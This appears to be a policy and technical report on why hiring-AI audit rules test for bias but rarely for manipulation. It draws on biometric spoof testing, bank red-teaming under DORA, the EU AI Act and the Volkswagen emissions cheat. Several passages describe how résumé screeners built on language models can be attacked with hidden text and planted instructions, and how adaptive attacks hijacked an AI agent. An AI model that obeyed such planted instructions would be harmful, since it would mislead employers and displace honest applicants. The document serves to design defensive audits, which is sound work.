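Testers measure two kinds of error. One is the share of attacks that the spoof detector accepts as genuine, which they calculate separately for each species. The other is the share of genuine attempts that it mistakes for attacks. To summarise the attack results, the standard takes the worst species instead of the average:

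$$\text{attack error rate} = \max_{s}\;\frac{\text{spoofs of species } s \text{ accepted}}{\text{spoofs of species } s \text{ presented}}$$

An example in the standard shows why. Testers present ten species to two readers, 100 times each. Reader A catches every spoof from nine species and none from the tenth, so it catches 90% overall. Reader B catches 85% of the spoofs from each species. Reader A has the better average, but anyone who learns to make the tenth species can get past it every time. Its worst-species error rate is 100%, compared with 15% for Reader B. Reader A would be the better choice only if something else prevented attackers from using the tenth species.

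Averages can mislead in the same way for résumé screeners. The warning that Mu and colleagues tested made attacks less successful on average, but had no effect on attacks using text that contradicted the job's requirements.

The maximum in the formula covers only species within a given "attack potential", which depends on the attacker's knowledge, proficiency, resources and motivation. A buyer can therefore ask for a reader that resists anything an amateur could make in an afternoon without requiring it to resist months of work by a specialist.

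The standard doesn't say how low the error rates must be, and it doesn't define levels of difficulty. *ISO/IEC 30107-3*, a guide by the vendor VU Security, says the most repeated mistake in the industry is believing that the standard defines such levels. The levels that vendors advertise come from iBeta, a testing laboratory, whose harder levels allow attackers more time, money and skill.

Google limits how often an Android phone's biometric reader may accept spoofs, and the limit depends on what the reader will be used for. A reader counts as strong only if it accepts no more than 7% of spoofs, and as weak if it accepts up to 20%. Only a strong reader may unlock an app's encryption keys.

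A perfect score is weaker evidence than it sounds. ID R&D, which sells software that detects fake faces, reports a perfect score at iBeta's Level 2. If a biometric reader accepts no spoofs in 100 attempts with one species of spoof, its true error rate for that species could still be as high as 3%, at the 95% confidence level. The result is also little evidence about species that the laboratory didn't try. ISO/IEC estimates that testers could easily define tens of thousands of fingerprint species from current materials, and that a proper analysis would take hundreds of thousands of attempts. Even then, the error rates wouldn't apply to new materials, and another laboratory might get different results from the same test.

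A vendor could also get an excellent attack result by refusing nearly everyone. The 2023 edition of the standard added a measure that makes this harder. It is the share of impostor attacks that the whole system accepts plus the share of genuine users it refuses. In ID R&D's worked example, a system accepts three of 1,000 attacks (0.3%) and refuses 425 of 10,000 genuine users (4.25%), for a total of 4.55%.

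This sum weights both error rates equally, which may not suit hiring. Suppose ten of 1,000 applicants hide text in their résumés, and a filter catches all ten but also flags 4.25% of the honest applicants. It will flag about 42 honest people, or about four for every manipulator. An employer needs to know both error rates and how common manipulation is before deciding what the filter should do with a flagged résumé.

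Résumé tests should be much cheaper than spoof tests. A spoof detector may have extra sensors, so testers often can't replay stored images and have to present physical objects again. A slight change in hardware or software can make earlier measurements useless. Changing a screening model can also make earlier résumé test results useless, but the tester can resubmit the same 500 files in minutes and spend the rest of the day trying new attacks.

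The standard covers only attacks at the sensor. It doesn't cover someone who bypasses the camera by feeding a fake video directly into the software. A proposed separate standard, ISO/IEC's *Biometric data injection attack detection*, covers these attacks but leaves out attacks at the sensor, so a buyer worried about both would need both tests. A résumé test can have a similar gap if the tester pastes plain text into the scoring model, because the test will miss any weakness in the software that converts applicants' PDFs.

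### Simulated attacks on banks

The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and other financial companies since January 2025. All but the smallest must test the systems behind their critical functions at least once a year. The testers must be independent but may be employees. Companies whose failure could damage the wider financial system must also undergo threat-led penetration testing, normally at least every three years. In these tests, hired attackers imitate the criminals or hostile states most likely to target the company.

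The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) lists the companies that must be tested, including systemically important banks, the largest insurers, and payment companies that handled more than €150 billion in each of the previous two years. Authorities can exempt a listed company if its risks don't justify a test, or add an unlisted one.

| Stage | Time allowed | What happens |
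|---|---|---|
| Research on threats | Typically about four weeks | An outside firm studies likely attackers and the bank's weak points |
| Attack | At least 12 weeks | Testers attack the bank's live systems |
| Attackers' report | Within four weeks of the attack's end | Testers describe what they did and found |
| Defenders' report and replay | Within ten weeks of the attack's end | The bank's security staff give their account and go through the attack with the testers |
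| Summary and repair plan | Within eight weeks of the authority's confirmation that both reports are complete | The bank sends the authority its findings and plans to fix each weakness |

The research keeps the test up to date. The outside firm proposes attack scenarios, and the bank chooses at least three. At most one may be based on a speculative future threat instead of current intelligence. A bank tested in 2026 and again in 2029 should therefore face different attacks without any change to the regulation.

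The test is also secret, because security staff would be more alert than usual if they knew about it. Only a small control team at the bank knows, and its members refer to the test by a code name. If the attackers get stuck, the control team can give them information or access to an internal network. The attackers can then test the inner defences even if the outer ones hold or would take a real attacker more than 12 weeks to get through.

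DORA allows banks to use their own employees as attackers if the authority approves, but every third test must use outsiders. The large banks that the European Central Bank supervises directly must always use outsiders. An external team needs a manager with at least five years' experience of such tests and at least two other members with two years each. A bank can depart from these requirements in exceptional circumstances, but the authority can block testers it considers unqualified. New York sets no comparable requirements for bias auditors.

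Banks that use the same technology supplier can sometimes share a test of it. If separate tests might harm the supplier's other customers, the supplier can hire the testers itself, and the result counts for every participating bank. Many employers likewise use hiring tools from a few vendors. A shared test of those tools would produce fewer misleading duplicates than New York's audits if everyone knew it was shared.

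These tests have no pass mark. The European Central Bank's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025), a handbook for running them, says they are meant to give everyone involved insight into strengths and weaknesses. Afterwards, the authority issues an attestation confirming that the bank ran the test properly, but not that its defences were good. A bank whose test doesn't meet the requirements may have to repeat it and may not receive an attestation, according to the European Central Bank's *TIBER-EU SSM Implementation Guide* (2025).

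Because the test has no pass mark, banks have less reason to choose weak attackers or hide bad results. The Commission also strongly encourages authorities to use test managers who aren't supervising the same bank at the time. The bank must still write a plan, which supervisors see, that explains the underlying cause of each finding, names the people responsible for fixing it and sets an expected completion date. If a vendor tested its hiring tool without a pass mark, no supervisor would be expecting a repair plan.

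The detailed results stay confidential, which is sensible because criminals could use them to break in. Publishing general findings is a reasonable compromise. Britain's equivalent programme, CBEST, used to share results only with the firms that took part, according to Linklaters' *Cyber focus UK regulators publish 2023 CBEST findings* (2023), but regulators now publish an anonymised summary every year.

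The latest summary, the Bank of England's *2025 CBEST Thematic* (2025), covers 13 tests and 469 successful attack tactics, or about 36 per test. Many of the weaknesses were basic. Staff kept passwords in spreadsheets, helpdesks didn't check who was calling, and some systems lacked security updates. The Bank warns that quick fixes often leave the underlying weakness in place.

CBEST had its tenth anniversary in 2024, according to the Bank of England's *2024 CBEST Thematic* (2024), so the 2025 results show that such tests can still find serious problems after a decade. The results don't show whether the tests have made banks safer, because the firms and attacks change from year to year, and 469 successes can't be turned into a success rate without the number of failed attempts.

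A test of this size would be excessive for most hiring tools. The handbook gives cost as one reason to test only every three years, which would be far too rare for a résumé screener whose vendor replaces the language model twice a year.

### Hostile users of general-purpose AI models

Article 55 of the EU AI Act, which has applied since August 2025, requires adversarial testing of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". These are the most advanced models, whose capabilities could cause harm on a large scale. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this category if its training took more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations.

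Providers must carry out adversarial tests and document them. Nolte and colleagues explain that the testers can be employees, outsiders or both, and cite the example of red teaming, in which people simulate attacks on the model. Providers must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from physical and online attacks, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

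A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives providers a way to show they comply. Its safety chapter, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, is far more detailed than Article 55. The experts who led the drafting assumed the chapter would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies. They warned that hundreds of models could pass the computing threshold within a few years, and urged the Commission to keep the duties focused on the most advanced ones.

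A company that signs the Code must write a safety framework that sets out which risks it would accept and why. It then runs short evaluations at points chosen in advance, such as whenever training compute reaches a certain amount. Before release, it must identify and analyse the model's systemic risks, decide whether they are acceptable, and, if they aren't, add protections and reassess the model. The evaluations must be reproducible, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published final version of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice*.

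The company reports its measures to the EU's AI Office. Whenever it changes the framework, it must record what changed and why, with a date and version number. The Code also calls for independent outside evaluators, but exempts models similar to ones already shown to be safe and companies that can't find anyone qualified.

As under Article 15, the provider decides what result is good enough, but here the AI Office receives the provider's explanation without having to ask for it. This will make little difference if nobody at the Office can judge the explanation, so the Code's drafters asked for the Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people.

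These tests mostly involve different attackers from the ones employers worry about. The Code names four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. A typical tester pretends to be a user who wants help with a weapon. A model could refuse every such request and still give a high score to a résumé with invented experience hidden in white text. The Code also applies to models, not to the products other companies build with them, though providers should take foreseeable uses into account.

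Fairness between groups is not one of the four named risks. Signatories must also consider other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights, so a provider could decide that its model might cause large-scale discrimination and test for it. But the Code doesn't require providers to compare groups. Article 55 is almost the reverse of Local Law 144, because it requires adversarial testing but lets the provider decide whether to test for fairness.

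Article 55 also lacks an explicit duty to make these models resilient to accidental problems such as noisy data, according to Nolte and colleagues. Article 15 may require a hiring vendor to deal with such problems in its tool, but Article 55 doesn't expressly require the company that made the underlying model to do the same.

### Cars that were clean only in the laboratory

For decades, European authorities approved new cars with a laboratory test that lasted about 20 minutes. The car stood on rollers while a driver followed a published sequence of speeds. The legal limit on nitrogen oxides from diesel cars fell from 500 milligrams per kilometre in 2000 to 80 in 2014, and new models still passed the test.

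On the road, emissions fell much less. In 2014 the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, reported that modern diesel cars emitted in real driving, on average, about seven times the new European limit. That would be roughly 560 milligrams per kilometre, which is above the limit 14 years earlier.

Some of this was fraud. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that Volkswagen had installed software that detected emissions tests from signs such as the steering wheel's position, which hardly changes when a car is on rollers. The software ran the full emissions controls only during tests, so the cars emitted up to 40 times the American limit on the road. Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

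But carmakers could exploit the test without detecting it. They knew its speeds, temperature range and length, so they could design the controls to work well under those conditions and less well elsewhere. If a test used a published list of 50 hidden instructions, a hiring vendor could similarly block those 50, report an attack success rate of zero and leave its tool open to instructions that weren't on the list.

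The EU added an on-road emissions test for new models in September 2017 and extended it to all new cars two years later. The car is driven for 90 to 120 minutes in towns, on country roads and on motorways while portable equipment measures its emissions. Traffic, weather and the route vary within set bounds. At first, a car could emit 2.1 times the laboratory limit, or 168 milligrams per kilometre. The EU later cut this to 1.43 times the limit, or 114 milligrams.

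The road test seems to have reduced emissions. In 2019 Germany's motoring association, ADAC, reported that diesel cars approved under it emitted about three-quarters less nitrogen oxide than earlier cars that had to meet the same laboratory limit. The scandal and better exhaust treatment probably also contributed. But manufacturers already knew how to build cleaner diesels, and the road test gave them a strong reason to do it.

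Official carbon dioxide figures, by comparison, still come from a laboratory. The ICCT estimated that real emissions exceeded the official figures by about 9% for cars new in 2001 and 42% for those new in 2015. A more realistic laboratory test began replacing the old one in 2017. In Germany, the gap was about 8% for cars new in 2018 but grew to 14% for those new in 2022. The better fixed test helped, but carmakers then seem to have started adapting to it too.

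### Predictable tests and outside checks

Changing the attacks keeps a test informative but makes its results harder to compare. A supervisor can't rank two banks if hired attackers used different methods against each, and ISO/IEC warns that even similar spoof tests may not give comparable error rates. The road test for cars addresses this by fixing the limit but letting the conditions vary, so a manufacturer knows what result it needs but not the exact test conditions.

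A pass mark also affects how companies behave. Banks can learn from a test with no pass mark because a supervisor reads the findings and follows up on the repairs. Without such a supervisor, the test could easily become a formality. But a predictable test with a pass mark rewards companies for preparing for the test instead of the problem, as carmakers did.

Neither approach removes the need to check products after approval. National authorities in the EU must now test cars already on sale, at least one for every 40,000 registered the year before. Such checks matter even more for software that vendors can update overnight.

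Outsiders also need to be able to run their own tests. The Volkswagen case began when researchers at West Virginia University used portable equipment to measure emissions from three diesel cars on American roads. Two of the cars, both Volkswagens, far exceeded the limit, one by as much as 35 times. The researchers didn't need the manufacturer's permission, because anyone can rent or borrow a car. But to send 500 altered résumés through a commercial screener, a researcher usually has to get an account from the vendor or apply for real jobs under invented names.

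## Why fairness entered the rules and robustness mostly did not

Regulators know how to require testing against attack, as the rules for banks, cars and the most powerful AI models show. There are at least five possible reasons why most hiring rules don't require it, and each would lead one to expect a different pattern:

| Possible reason | What one would expect to find |
|---|---|
| Inheritance | Rules that grew out of civil rights law compare groups, while rules that grew out of product safety law also cover attacks |
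| Who is harmed | Rules require attack tests where a failure hurts outsiders, but not where it seems to hurt only the buyer |
| Measurement | Rules avoid anything that has no agreed formula |
| Cost, data and access | Rules require only what an auditor can do with existing records |
| Separate professions | Security specialists take no part in writing hiring rules or in the audits that follow |

New York City is the best place to test these explanations, because it published what people told it while it was writing its rules.

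### What commenters asked for

New York City's *Comments Received by the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection* (2023) contains the responses to the second draft of the rules for Local Law 144. *Auditing Work* counted 46 comments, including 13 from civil society organisations, seven from software developers and four from audit firms. The commenters disagreed mainly about which tools the law should cover and how independent the auditors had to be.

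Nobody in the collection asked for a security test or a test of what happens when applicants try to influence a tool, but several people wanted audits to check whether the tools work. Julia Stoyanovich, a computer scientist at New York University, asked for this in three sets of testimony between June 2022 and January 2023. The main evidence was the audit of Humantic AI and Crystal by Rhea and colleagues, which Stoyanovich had worked on.

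Jiahao Chen, who owns the consultancy Responsible Artificial Intelligence, pointed out that hiring by coin toss would pass a bias audit because it favours no group, even though it ignores everyone's qualifications. Chen wanted audits to test whether a tool's data have any predictive value. The New York Civil Liberties Union (NYCLU) wanted them to assess whether a tool's methods measure ability to do the job in a scientifically valid way.

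A validity check might not have covered manipulation, because a tool can predict job performance well until applicants learn how to influence its scores. But an auditor who had to explain what a score meant would have had a reason to ask how easily applicants could change it.

Two comments came close to discussing adversarial robustness. Data & Society, a research institute, described a test in which journalists found that a video-interview tool gave significantly different results if candidates wore glasses or a headscarf, changed the lighting or had a bookshelf behind them. Any applicant could exploit this by changing their background. Data & Society used the example mostly to argue about bias, since a headscarf can reveal someone's religion and glasses correct a disability.

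The NYCLU gave the example of a tool that uses weekly working hours. An auditor might test it on payroll records, although candidates would report their own hours. The NYCLU wanted the published audit to disclose this difference and assess its likely effect. It didn't mention that candidates have a reason to exaggerate.

Commenters worried about gaming by employers and vendors rather than by applicants. Resolution Economics, a consulting firm, warned that someone could fabricate test data to make a biased tool look unbiased. Chen warned that companies could stop auditors from publishing unfavourable results. Frida Polli and Sara Kassir, formerly of the hiring-software company pymetrics, suggested a list of tools that should need a bias audit. The list included software that verifies applicants' employment history or credibility, so they treated a check on dishonest applicants as another possible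 source of bias.

The collection covers only one round of comments, although some commenters attached or repeated their earlier ones. Someone may have asked for security tests at another stage.

### How the city responded

The final rule of April 2023 includes several technical changes that commenters wanted. BABL AI, an audit firm, had asked that the example for a scoring tool include the number of applicants, and the final version does. Business groups had asked how to handle applicants who don't state their race or sex, and Holistic AI, another audit firm, had warned that ratios for very small groups mean little. The rule addresses both problems.

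These changes all improve the comparison between groups. The final rule added no check on whether a tool works. The NYCLU had also asked that the published summary name the version tested, but the rule doesn't require it.

The city also narrowed the law's scope. The statute covers tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. The first draft of the rules, in September 2022, defined that phrase almost as narrowly as the final rule does, but it also covered tools whose output was used to "modify" other conclusions, not only to overrule them. The second draft and the final rule left out "modify". The city said it wanted a "focused" definition.

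BABL AI said employers very rarely used tools in any of the ways this definition covers. The NYCLU pointed out that an employer could avoid auditing either of two tools by giving them equal weight. Jennifer Gutiérrez, who chaired the city council's technology committee, told the New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection that the draft was "gutting much of the original intent of this law".

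Some of the exclusions cover software that is especially easy to manipulate. Credo AI, which sells software for managing AI risks, warned that the draft would leave out a system that scores résumés by matching keywords with the job description. Hidden keywords are an obvious way to fool such a system. *Auditing Work* explains that the final rule still excludes tools whose weights people set by hand. The city also kept the exemption for software that converts a PDF into text, although Fred Oswald, a psychologist at Rice University, objected that the text often contributes to a score.

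Lobbying probably contributed to the narrower scope, as some auditors said in interviews for *Auditing Work*. That study isn't entirely neutral, because one of its authors, Jacob Metcalf, wrote Data & Society's comment against the narrow definition. But the city refused three requests from business groups. They wanted it to let employers use their own staff as auditors, to not require separate results for combinations of sex and race, and to accept a general statement on adverse impact instead of published ratios. The narrow definition reduced the number of audits but doesn't explain why the remaining ones only have to compare groups.

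### Inheritance from older laws

The best-documented explanation is that New York borrowed its test from civil rights law. The city said its calculations were consistent with the federal Uniform Guidelines, and commenters with different interests supported that approach. Rafael Espinal, a former council member who headed the Freelancers Union, praised the city for building its audits on the "well-established concept of disparate impact analysis". Merve Hickok, an AI ethics researcher, argued that employers and vendors should have been calculating impact ratios for decades, so the law shouldn't add much work. The software vendor Workday wanted the rules to follow the Guidelines even more closely.

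The city therefore had a formula, a set of demographic categories and a body of law that employers already knew, but it had nothing comparable for robustness.

The other rules mostly fit this pattern. The hiring rules in California and Illinois also belong to civil rights law, and neither state requires attack tests. The EU AI Act follows the model of product safety law, where resistance to attack fits naturally.

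According to *Auditing Work*, New York put the audit duty on employers rather than developers mainly because the city's jurisdiction is limited, and the companies that develop these tools are unlikely to be based there. This made the European approach harder to copy, though perhaps not impossible. The EU regulates foreign companies that sell AI systems in its market, and New York could have tried something similar.

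Older laws made some choices easier for lawmakers but did not force them. New York adopted only the Guidelines' comparison of groups, although the Guidelines also contain rules on validation and allow employers to keep their tests secure. Precedent is therefore a better explanation for the ratio the city included than for what it left out. The EU added duties on bias to a law modelled on product safety.

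### Harm to applicants and harm to employers

Discrimination harms applicants, who can sue, whereas a tool that applicants can fool seems to harm the employer, which chose the tool and can replace it. Lawmakers might reasonably decide that employers don't need legal protection from that harm.

This fits much of the evidence from other fields. Attack tests are compulsory for large banks and the most powerful AI models, whose failures can hurt people who had no say in their security. Colorado's insurance rules, by contrast, don't require tests for manipulation, and insurers already check applicants' answers because false ones cost them money. The EU AI Act is an exception because it requires resistance to attack even in a hiring tool that an employer buys for its own use.

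The weakness in the argument is that manipulation also harms honest applicants. If an employer has a fixed number of interview places, anyone who gets one through manipulation takes it from someone else. NYU Langone Health told the New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection that it had received 368,536 applications for 12,796 positions in a year. If 1% of those applications contained hidden text, roughly the rate in hireEZ's files, there would be about 3,700 of them. If the text got one in ten of those applicants an undeserved interview, about 370 other people would lose one and probably never find out.

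The employer's self-interest protects these people only weakly. Suppose an employer interviews ten of 100 applicants, and the 80th-best uses hidden text to take the place of the tenth-best. The interviewer soon realises this candidate is unqualified, and one of the other nine gets the job. The employer has wasted half an hour, but the tenth-best applicant has lost any chance of being hired. Preventing this may not be worth the money to the employer. The employer also never meets the people it misses, so it has little idea how often this happens.

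Discrimination law won't usually help the displaced applicant either, unless the manipulation or the tool favoured one protected group over another. Lawmakers may have ignored the problem because they thought employers could protect themselves, but that is a poor reason to keep ignoring it.

None of the comments shows that New York's lawmakers reasoned this way. Stoyanovich argued that tools that don't work hurt both job seekers and employers. Selvena Brooks-Powers, a council member who had voted for the law, described its goals as a less biased and more transparent hiring process. Lawmakers with those goals would have focused on discrimination even if nobody had thought about who is harmed by a manipulated ranking.

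### What a passed attack test proves

Auditors who apply the same formula to the same records should get the same impact ratio, but the attack success rate for a screener may vary widely depending on who attacks it. One person might try ten tricks copied from the internet and report a rate of zero, while another spends a week designing new ones and reports 30%, and both reports could be accurate.

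Running more tests doesn't solve this problem. Suppose a tester submits 500 manipulated résumés and none of them changes the decision. If the tester had drawn them at random from some larger collection of attacks, the highest success rate $p$ consistent with the result, at the 95% confidence level, would satisfy

$$(1-p)^{500}=0.05$$

This gives $p \approx 0.6\%$, but the limit applies only to attacks from that collection. An attack that wasn't in it could work every time. Testing 5,000 résumés from the same collection would lower the limit to 0.06% but provide no information about attacks outside it.

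Passing a robustness test shows only that the tester's attacks failed. Security researchers have repeatedly designed new attacks to break defences that had passed fixed tests, and succeeded. A careful report would therefore claim only that a particular version of a tool withstood particular attacks by a tester with a stated amount of knowledge and time. An employer can use that information to compare tools that took the same test, but it doesn't guarantee that a tool will withstand other attacks.

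This difficulty is real but doesn't explain the gap well. Biometric testers face the same problem and still report error rates for specified kinds of spoof. The EU requires large banks to undergo test attacks but sets no pass mark.

New York also accepted much uncertainty about how to measure fairness. For tools that return scores, the first draft compared each group's average score. The second compared the share of each group scoring above the median, as the AI-testing company TruEra had recommended. The Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology, whose members specialise in employee selection, objected that this method was neither in the authoritative texts on adverse impact nor common in case law. The job site Indeed gave an example in which two groups had similar median scores but an impact ratio of only 0.21 at a cut-off of 70.

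New York City kept the median method for measuring fairness even though it was disputed, so it could also have adopted an imperfect measure of robustness. Measurement problems better explain why the EU AI Act sets no numerical limits than why New York requires no attack tests.

### Cost, data and access

An auditor can calculate an impact ratio from records alone, but an attack test requires a working copy of the tool, which the vendor usually controls. Attack tests would also have raised the cost of a law that many companies already considered expensive. The job site Indeed estimated that the United States had only about 200 qualified bias auditors and predicted a large backlog.

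But the records were much harder to get than this explanation implies. Workday told the New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection that laws and contracts limited its access to customers' data. BSA, a software industry group, gave the example of an employer with 1,000 applicants, of whom only 750 disclose their race, ethnicity and sex. The New York Staffing Association said staffing firms and most small employers don't collect this data.

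The US Chamber of Commerce and BSA wanted test data to be the default for audits that vendors arrange, and the software company SAP wanted only test data. Attack tests need this kind of data, so accepting either request would have removed one obstacle to them. The city kept real records as the rule, which makes sense for measuring fairness because invented applicants may not resemble real ones.

Access helps explain who performs the tests in other fields. The EU AI Act makes the provider responsible for testing, and European banking law makes the bank responsible. Each controls its system and can let testers in. An auditor hired by an employer has no such control, although New York could have tried to solve this by barring employers from using a tool unless its vendor offered a test account.

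### Separate professions

Security testing has its own experts, budgets and laws, and few of its experts seem to work on hiring audits. When the auditors in *Auditing Work* explained what qualified them, they cited social statistics, software engineering, human resources and occupational psychology. The study doesn't mention anyone who cited experience attacking software.

The comments show signs of the same division. BSA's members include the security companies CrowdStrike and Trend Micro, but in its letter BSA mentions cybersecurity only as a field with better-established standards than AI auditing. ForHumanity, a charity that writes audit criteria for AI systems, lists cybersecurity among its main concerns but didn't ask the city for security tests.

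Robust Intelligence, an AI-testing company, responded to Local Law 144 by advertising a service that calculates selection rates and impact ratios and raises an alert when a group's rate falls below 80% of the highest group's rate. The advertisement doesn't mention attacks. This omission is weak evidence of a professional divide, because the company had good reason to sell what the law required. The law may have created a profession of bias auditors, rather than being shaped by existing professions.

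The NIST framework and the EU AI Act cover both fairness and robustness. But even in Europe, the draft standards on attacks and bias are separate documents.

### Documented causes and plausible ones

Of the five explanations, only inheritance has direct evidence as a cause of New York's choice, because the city cited the federal source of its formula. The evidence for the other four is mostly that they fit the pattern of rules.

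In New York, it seems more likely that attack tests never came up than that officials considered them and found them too difficult or expensive. Nothing in the comments suggests that the discussion got as far as measurement or cost. The likely reason is that the people involved were thinking about discrimination and had little contact with security specialists.

Timing may have contributed. OpenAI released ChatGPT less than two months before the January 2023 comments, so few people had reason to worry about résumés with hidden instructions for language models. But some applicants had been hiding keywords in their résumés since at least 2019, and anyone familiar with recruitment could have raised that problem.

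Prompt injection in résumés was well known when Colorado replaced its AI Act in May 2026, but the new law still didn't require attack tests, so timing doesn't explain why newer laws omit them. The new law also dropped the old act's annual impact assessments, which suggests that Colorado's lawmakers had become reluctant to require companies to assess their tools at all.

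## How an audit standard could require useful robustness evidence

A standard could require the vendor of a hiring tool to write down what the tool should withstand, then have an independent auditor try to prove the vendor wrong. Published recommendations already cover most of this. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues, 2026) proposes the broadest set, with 43 requirements drawn from 74 earlier studies. When 128 people who work with AI rated these requirements, about 81% of the ratings were favourable, and the comments led to one more requirement, on components supplied by other companies.

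The ratings deserve only modest weight because more than half of the respondents were under 25, and about two-fifths had less than a year's experience assessing robustness. Owotogbe and colleagues have not yet tested whether the requirements work in real audits. The requirements also cover every kind of AI system, so the details for hiring have to come from elsewhere.

### The vendor's claim and the threat model

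Owotogbe and colleagues recommend starting an audit from a specific claim instead of from whichever test is available. The claim names the system, the conditions and the acceptable result. For a résumé screener, it might be that if an applicant who has seen only the job advertisement adds hidden text to a rejected résumé, the résumé is shortlisted no more than 5% of the time, whatever kind of hidden text the applicant chooses. An auditor can test this claim, unlike a claim that the tool is "secure against manipulation".

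The threat model should describe the people who actually send documents to the tool. One is an applicant who copies a trick from the internet and tries it once. Another uses an AI assistant to write 50 versions of a résumé and test them on a similar public model. A third is a paid résumé service that sends hundreds of applications through the same vendor's tool and learns which ones succeed. A tool that withstands the applicant's copied trick might still fail against the résumé service.

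Owotogbe and colleagues let a vendor exclude some threats if it gives reasons. A vendor could reasonably exclude forged degree certificates if employers check degrees separately. It could not reasonably exclude hidden skills on the grounds that its model ignores hidden instructions, because skills were the most common hidden text in hireEZ's files. The draft European standard from CEN-CENELEC already has a heading for assumptions about what attackers know.

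Some vendors will say that recruiters catch what the software misses. In that case the recruiters are part of the defence, and the auditor should test them too, for example by adding altered files to the ones they review. One respondent to the survey warned that human oversight can become "rubber-stamping".

### Stability tests first

A stability test changes a résumé's appearance but not its content. It should come first because it takes little effort to run, and because every later result is hard to interpret if the tool scores the same content differently from one file to the next.

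Rhea and colleagues showed how outsiders can audit a product without the vendor's help. Between November 2020 and September 2021, they audited Humantic AI and Crystal, the two personality-prediction products. They identified the assumptions behind each product, such as that a résumé should get the same scores in any file format. They then collected résumés from 89 graduate students at New York University and made versions that differed in one respect, such as the format or the presence of a LinkedIn link.

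For each personality trait, they calculated the rank correlation between the scores of two versions. The correlation equals 1 when both versions rank the applicants in the same order. They required at least 0.90, a minimum that psychologists have proposed for tests used to make decisions about individuals.

Humantic AI passed the file-format test, with correlations of at least 0.98 between PDF and Word versions. Crystal's correlations between PDF and plain text ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, and two of its four traits failed the test. Using a PDF roughly doubled two people's "steadiness" scores and roughly halved two others'. Crystal's median scores hardly changed, so comparing averages would not have revealed the problem.

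Humantic AI failed badly when the researchers added a LinkedIn link. The correlations between scores with and without the link ranged from 0.08 to 0.69. The two sets of scores were about four months apart, but Humantic AI had ranked people almost identically after one month, so the delay probably explains little of the change.

The link test was meant to check consistency, but it also exposed a security weakness. Humantic AI took information from LinkedIn, recorded which email address appeared with which profile, and reused that information whenever the address appeared again. The researchers found they could change a LinkedIn profile's scores by submitting a linked résumé that contained words such as "sneaky" and "adversarial".

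The audit included only students in technical fields. The researchers didn't examine the products' job-fit scores, so nobody knows how many hiring decisions would have changed. Both products may have changed since then. Humantic AI noticed the audit after a week and offered to collaborate, but the researchers declined. They had no reason to think the company changed its product in response, but they couldn't rule it out. A standard could address this by giving auditors a right of access and requiring the vendor to keep the tested version unchanged until the audit ends.

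A newer benchmark applies the same idea to language models. In *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, Chen and Xiao invented 102 candidates for 17 occupations and wrote five versions of each résumé. These included a wordier version, one with paragraphs instead of bullet points, one polished by AI, and one that imitated the errors software makes when it extracts text from a file. An automated check rejected five of the 510 résumés for failing its rules for preserving the facts. An auditor should run a similar check, since a rewrite that adds a qualification ought to change the score.

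Depending on the model, changing the presentation changed the result of 29% to 46% of comparisons between two candidates. These figures overstate how often the ranking reversed, because they also count ties that became narrow leads. The models were small, so a commercial product might do better.

A tool can easily be stable and still judge candidates badly. In the same benchmark, a simple keyword-matching method changed only 4% of its comparisons, but it gave the stronger candidate the higher score less than half the time. *Fairness Is Not Enough* describes a similar problem with bias tests, where several platforms seemed relatively unbiased but could not distinguish relevant from irrelevant experience. The auditor should therefore include some pairs in which one candidate is clearly better and report how often the tool prefers that candidate.

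### Manipulated inputs chosen by the auditor

The auditor should then manipulate the résumés. Owotogbe and colleagues recommend using attacks that match the claim being tested. The auditor should choose the attacks, because a vendor could choose ones that its tool already resists.

*Can AI Judge You?* suggests starting with three kinds of planted instruction: an outright request for a favourable decision, a false claim that someone in authority has waived a requirement, and a direction to accept weaker evidence. A hiring audit should also include hidden skills and experience, because most hidden text in real résumés contains no instructions.

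As *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models* recommends, the auditor should also test several manipulators at once, for example in pools with one, two and five. The paper adds that cut-offs deserve extra scrutiny, because a small gain there can change a decision. An auditor who picks mostly résumés just below the cut-off should say so in the report, because that sample will produce a higher success rate than a random one.

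A fixed set of attacks will soon be out of date. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, which the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation published in January 2025, shows how misleading old attacks can be. The best existing attack hijacked an AI agent running Claude 3.5 Sonnet 11% of the time. Testers then used one set of tasks to design new attacks against that model and tried them on tasks they had held back. The success rate rose to 81%. That model is old now, but a vendor could underestimate any model's vulnerability in the same way by testing it only against attacks designed for its predecessor.

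Holding back some tasks matters because a tester who tries hundreds of attacks on the same few résumés will eventually find one that works on those résumés by luck. In a hiring audit, the tester could develop attacks on résumés for one group of jobs and then report their success rate on résumés for another group.

CAISI also repeated five kinds of attack 25 times each, which raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%. The average stopped at 80% because some attacks kept failing while others nearly always worked. If every attack had an independent 57% chance on every attempt, at least one of 25 attempts would almost certainly succeed. An applicant usually gets one attempt per job, but a résumé service gets many, so the number of attempts an audit tests should depend on the threat model.

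Adaptive testing has no natural end. A standard should therefore set a minimum effort, and the report should state how many people tested the tool, how long they spent, how many submissions they made and what knowledge they had. Owotogbe and colleagues add that if a lack of money or time cuts the testing short, the auditor should narrow the conclusion to match.

### An example test record

In this invented record, the auditor tests the 5% claim on résumés the tool has rejected, because a shortlisted résumé cannot move onto the shortlist.

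| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Tool | Version 4.2, tested by uploading files as an applicant would |
| Attacker | An applicant who has seen only the job advertisement |
| Effort | Two testers, 40 hours |
| Sample | 300 rejected résumés, each paired with one manipulated copy |
| Moved onto the shortlist | 12 of 300 |
| With hidden instructions | 0 of 100 |
| With hidden skills | 2 of 100 |
| With hidden experience | 10 of 100 |
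| Moved when resubmitted unchanged | 0 of 300 |
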